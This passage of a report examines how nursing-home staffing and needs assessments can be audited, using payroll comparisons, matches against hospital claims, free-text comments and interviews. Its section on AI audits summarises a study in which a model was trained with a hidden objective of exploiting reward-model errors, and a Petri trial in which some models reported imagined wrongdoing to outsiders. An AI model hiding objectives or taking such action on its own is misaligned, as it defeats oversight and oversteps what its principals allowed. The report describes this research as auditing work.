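Hunterbrook Media's *Methodology* explains one such analysis, of the Ensign Group, the largest American nursing home chain. Hunterbrook has a financial interest in the result. Its affiliated investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, had bet that Ensign's share price would fall, and Hunterbrook Media was also working with law firms on the matter.

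The benchmark came from a 2025 study by Charlene Harrington and colleagues, and has the same range as the one that campaigners for residents use:

expected hours = 3.48 + 4.20 × ((case-mix index − 0.62) ÷ 3.22)^0.715.

The formula gives 3.48 hours per resident per day for the lowest possible index, 0.62, and 7.68 hours for the highest, 3.84. Riverbend, one of Ensign's homes, had an average index of 1.25, which works out to 4.79 hours. Its payroll showed 3.7 hours, 1.09 hours (23%) less than the formula gives.

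Hunterbrook Media's *Ensign* repeated this for 301 Ensign homes between July and November 2024. It estimated that they were 5.2 million staffing hours short and that closing the gap would cost about $161 million.

The estimate in dollars is less reliable than the estimate in hours. At Riverbend's average wage of $33.36, the missing 1.09 hours would cost about $36 per resident per day, but Hunterbrook's figure is $54.65. Hunterbrook subtracted the home's salary bill from the cost of all the expected hours. At the average wage, that bill would pay for only about 3.2 hours, not the 3.7 on the payroll. Agency staff, whose pay may appear elsewhere in the accounts, could explain the difference. Hunterbrook also added up the shortfalls from months when homes were below the benchmark without subtracting the surpluses from months when they were above it.

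Ensign declined to comment to the Orange County Business Journal, but the paper's *Ensign Group Faces Short Sellers Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company told analysts at the bank UBS that the payroll data are incomplete and do not fully reflect staffing. Ensign also argued that insurers and government payers would not keep referring patients to homes with poor results.

California's attorney general, who was reviewing Ensign's plan to buy a home called St. Elizabeth, asked outside experts to look at the claims. Ensign told the attorney general that its Californian homes do not engage in the alleged practices. Whaley (2026), in *Supplement to the Initial Report on Health Impact Assessment*, compared 70 Ensign homes in California with more than 1,000 others in 2024 and 2025, using two benchmarks:

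| Benchmark | Ensign homes | Other homes |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, based on the national average | 0.09 hours above | 0.29 hours above |
| Harrington and colleagues | 0.81 hours below | 0.60 hours below |

After adjusting for acuity, Ensign's homes had about 12 minutes less staff time per resident per day than other Californian homes on either benchmark. Whether they had enough staff depends on which benchmark is right. Whaley also found that acuity-adjusted staffing was about 3% to 5% lower in the later quarters after Ensign bought a home. Staffing had already been falling before the purchases, so Whaley did not conclude that Ensign caused the drop.

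Different checks on the same home can disagree widely, as they did at St. Elizabeth, which Ensign has managed since June 2025. Farrell (2026), in *Supplement to Health Care Impact Statement*, reports that the home's nursing hours rose from 3.75 per resident per day in early 2025 to 4.76 a year later. That was above the Californian average and helped the home earn four stars out of five for staffing. But Harrington's formula gives 5.48 hours for its residents, who have complex needs, and state inspectors' findings earned the home only one star. The home also admitted 474 new residents in 2025, up from 219 the year before, and Farrell points out that each admission takes nurses a lot of time.

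An auditor can check whether staffing responds to needs at all without settling which staffing benchmark is correct. Hunterbrook Media found that Ensign homes with higher acuity had more staff, but it found no statistically significant rise in staffing when acuity rose within a home. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest response is still possible. If staffing hours don't change when assessed needs change, the assessment isn't determining the rota.

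Daily payroll data can also reveal shortages that a monthly total hides, such as the one the Brookdale settlement's reports could miss. But the results need careful interpretation. Hunterbrook counted a California home with 3.497 hours per resident as breaking the state minimum of 3.5, a shortfall of about 11 seconds.

Payroll audits are good at finding overridden needs if the payroll records are accurate. Hunterbrook Media later published allegations that payroll records had been falsified, made by people who contacted it after its first article. Even with accurate records, a payroll audit cannot detect that the woman with dementia needs half an hour of company, because that need affects neither the case-mix index nor the expected hours.

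### Checking whether the records are true

Assessments can also be wrong about things they do cover. In September 2025 the inspector general of the US health department published *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, which checked nursing homes' reports of serious falls against hospital records.

Nursing homes must record in their assessments any fall that causes a major injury, and CMS publishes each home's rate of these falls. The inspector general's staff searched a year of Medicare hospital claims for people admitted with a major injury after a fall. They looked for a nursing home discharge within a day of each admission, then checked whether the home's assessment mentioned the fall. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls.

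Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital records, compared with about a third at homes with rates of 5% or more. Part of this difference is automatic, since leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate. But a family choosing the home with the lowest rate may well be choosing one that doesn't report its falls. One large home in New York with five stars overall reported three of its 13 hospital-recorded falls.

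The review did not establish why homes left falls out. Some may have hidden them, and others may have filled in the form carelessly or never updated it after hearing from the hospital. A wish to look good on the published long-stay rate would not alone explain why homes left out 54% of short-stay residents' falls but only 27% of long-stay residents' falls. The unreported share also ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, so local training or inspection could make a large difference.

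Home care has a similar problem. HHS OIG (2026) said in a webinar that an earlier check had found 55% of serious falls missing from patients' assessments. CMS accepted both recommendations in the nursing home report, but HHS OIG still lists them as not implemented, with an update due in January 2027.

Matching two sets of records works only for events that appear in both. The review could not check falls that did not lead to a Medicare-paid hospital stay. Matching also can't detect that a resident sat alone all afternoon, because that produces no hospital claim.

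### Letting people name the need

On a tick-box form, people fit what they have noticed into categories the designers chose in advance. If people answer in their own words, a reader can group the answers afterwards, and the groups can include things the designers never thought of.

On the Finnish rating form, nurses rate the shift and mark which of 11 factors made it harder or easier, such as supervising students or working with doctors. A twelfth line is for "other factors". An analysis in 2002 found that this line helped to explain nurses' workload even after accounting for the named factors. The list was therefore missing something important, but the analysis could not show what it was.

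Fagerström and Vainikainen went through 2,394 comments that nurses at 11 hospitals had written on that line. They selected 1,351 for analysis, labelled them and sorted the labels into 17 groups. Telephone calls accounted for 148 comments and computer systems for 68, and neither was on the form. Other nurses complained of faulty alarms and an office at 28°C, and one reported that work felt lighter when Finland won the ice hockey world championships. Many comments repeated factors that the form already listed.

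The researchers were studying other sources of work, so they set aside comments about the care of particular patients. Those comments would be the first place to look for patients' unrecorded needs.

The number of comments matters too. Suppose that one comment in 200 would mention a certain need. The chance of finding at least one mention in n comments is

1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is 39% for 100 comments and more than 99% for 1,351. If nobody has noticed the need, the chance is zero however many comments there are. The counts are also a poor guide to size. Telephone calls attracted about twice as many comments as computers, but they need not have taken twice as much time. Once free text has revealed a need, somebody still has to measure how common it is.

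A log of overrides can work in a similar way if managers explain each one in their own words. An auditor who read twenty notes about frightened residents at five o'clock would probably notice the pattern. But the log will be misleading if managers can't safely give their real reasons. Patricia McNeal, the Brookdale manager in Jacksonville, scheduled extra carers as "training" staff, so a log of her decisions would have recorded a need for training. A log also can't help where assessors can't override the result, as in Australia's home care system.

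Complaints are useful because nobody has to design a form for them. After managers in Chicago complained about small lifts, Brookdale sent somebody to time the trips. But staff are less likely to report problems when they are busiest. A senior nurse in Wales told Allen and colleagues that when a ward has no reported incidents, its care might be good or its staff might not have had time to report any. Residents with advanced dementia rarely complain in writing.

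Surveys of missed care reach more people, but most use a fixed list of tasks. Those surveys can find a need that a staffing tool omits only if their designers thought to include it. A blank line at the end, where respondents could write in anything the list leaves out, would help, as it did in Finland.

Observation does not depend on anyone reporting a need, but what it finds depends on whom the observer follows. Most time studies follow staff, so they record the care that takes place and would miss the woman's fear unless a carer happened to respond to it. An observer who sits near a resident from four until six also sees the time when nobody comes. Following residents is slow and intrusive, and a home can follow only a few of them, so it might do this where other evidence suggests a problem, such as on the unit where relatives complain most.

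Interviews can explain what an observer sees. Residents tend to give a polite answer to "How satisfied are you with your care?", but asking "What was the worst part of yesterday?" may reveal a need that no form records. Relatives can often answer for residents who can't, though they know most about the hours when they visit. Residents may speak more freely to someone who doesn't work for the home, because they depend on its staff for needs such as meals and getting out of bed.

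### Open-ended audits of AI models

Tests of AI models usually check for a fixed list of faults, so they can miss faults that aren't on the list, just as a fixed assessment form can miss needs it doesn't cover. Some researchers have begun to look for faults beyond those listed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a hidden flaw. They trained it on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. The finished model also exploited errors it had only read about. Ordinary safety checklists don't cover behavior such as adding unnecessary chocolate to recipes.

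Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them talked to the model, searched its training data and studied its internal workings, and found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and didn't find it. One experiment with four teams can't establish how much access auditors need, but the result suggests that conversation alone may not be enough. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know.

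In 2025 Anthropic also released Petri, a program in which one AI model plays users and sets up situations for another, and a third scores the transcripts. Researchers supply a short instruction for each situation and the program generates the rest. In a trial on 14 models, some models that discovered wrongdoing at an imaginary company tried to report it to outsiders. A few did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea, which researchers would probably not have thought to put on a checklist.

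Petri's search is more open than its scoring. The third model scores each transcript on a fixed set of qualities, so a harm outside that set may appear in a transcript without affecting any score. To find such harms, somebody has to read at least some of the transcripts, much as the Finnish researchers read the comments. A 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues supports this, because judges without a rubric noticed a loss of accuracy that the rubric did not cover.

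### When the new measure becomes a target

Once an audit has found a need, the natural response is to start measuring it. If the measure then affects ratings or money, people have a reason to improve the number without meeting the need. Serious falls, for example, matter a great deal and are easy to define, but publishing the rates gave homes a reason not to report them. HHS OIG notes that Medicare payments will also depend on this measure in future, which will give homes more reason not to report falls.

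CMS plans to add hospital claims to the calculation, so a home can no longer hide a fall just by leaving it off a form. This should help a lot, but it could also give a home a reason not to send an injured resident to hospital, which would be worse for the resident than a false form.

An organisation can reduce the problem by keeping some of its checks separate from rewards. It might use one measure to set staffing and another to test whether the staffing works, or interview a few residents each month without scoring their answers. AI developers face the same choice. If they train a model on the faults an audit found, auditors have to look for different faults next time, because they can no longer learn much from a good result on the old tests.

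The table sets out what each practice can find.

| Practice | Unrecorded need | Unweighted need | Overridden need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one answer and recalculate | No | Yes | No |
| Compare people with equal scores on an outside outcome | Sometimes, if it affects the outcome | Yes, if it affects the outcome | Not reliably |
| Calibrate against nurses' ratings | Adds hours without naming the need | Adds hours without naming the need | Shows a shortage but not its cause |
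| Compare payroll with assessed needs | No | No | Yes |
| Match assessments to hospital claims | No, but finds false answers | No | No |
| Log overrides and complaints in people's own words | Yes, if people feel free to report it | Yes | Yes, if the log includes refused requests |
| Survey missed care from a fixed list | Only if the need is on the survey's list | Only if the need is on the survey's list | Shows missed care but not its cause |
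| Follow residents through the day | Yes, if the need is visible | Yes, if the need is visible | Only with the computed hours as well |
| Interview residents, relatives and staff | Yes, if somebody has noticed it | Yes | Sometimes, if staff know about the cap |
| Probe an AI model without a checklist | Yes, if a person recognises the fault | Yes, but not its cause | Not applicable |
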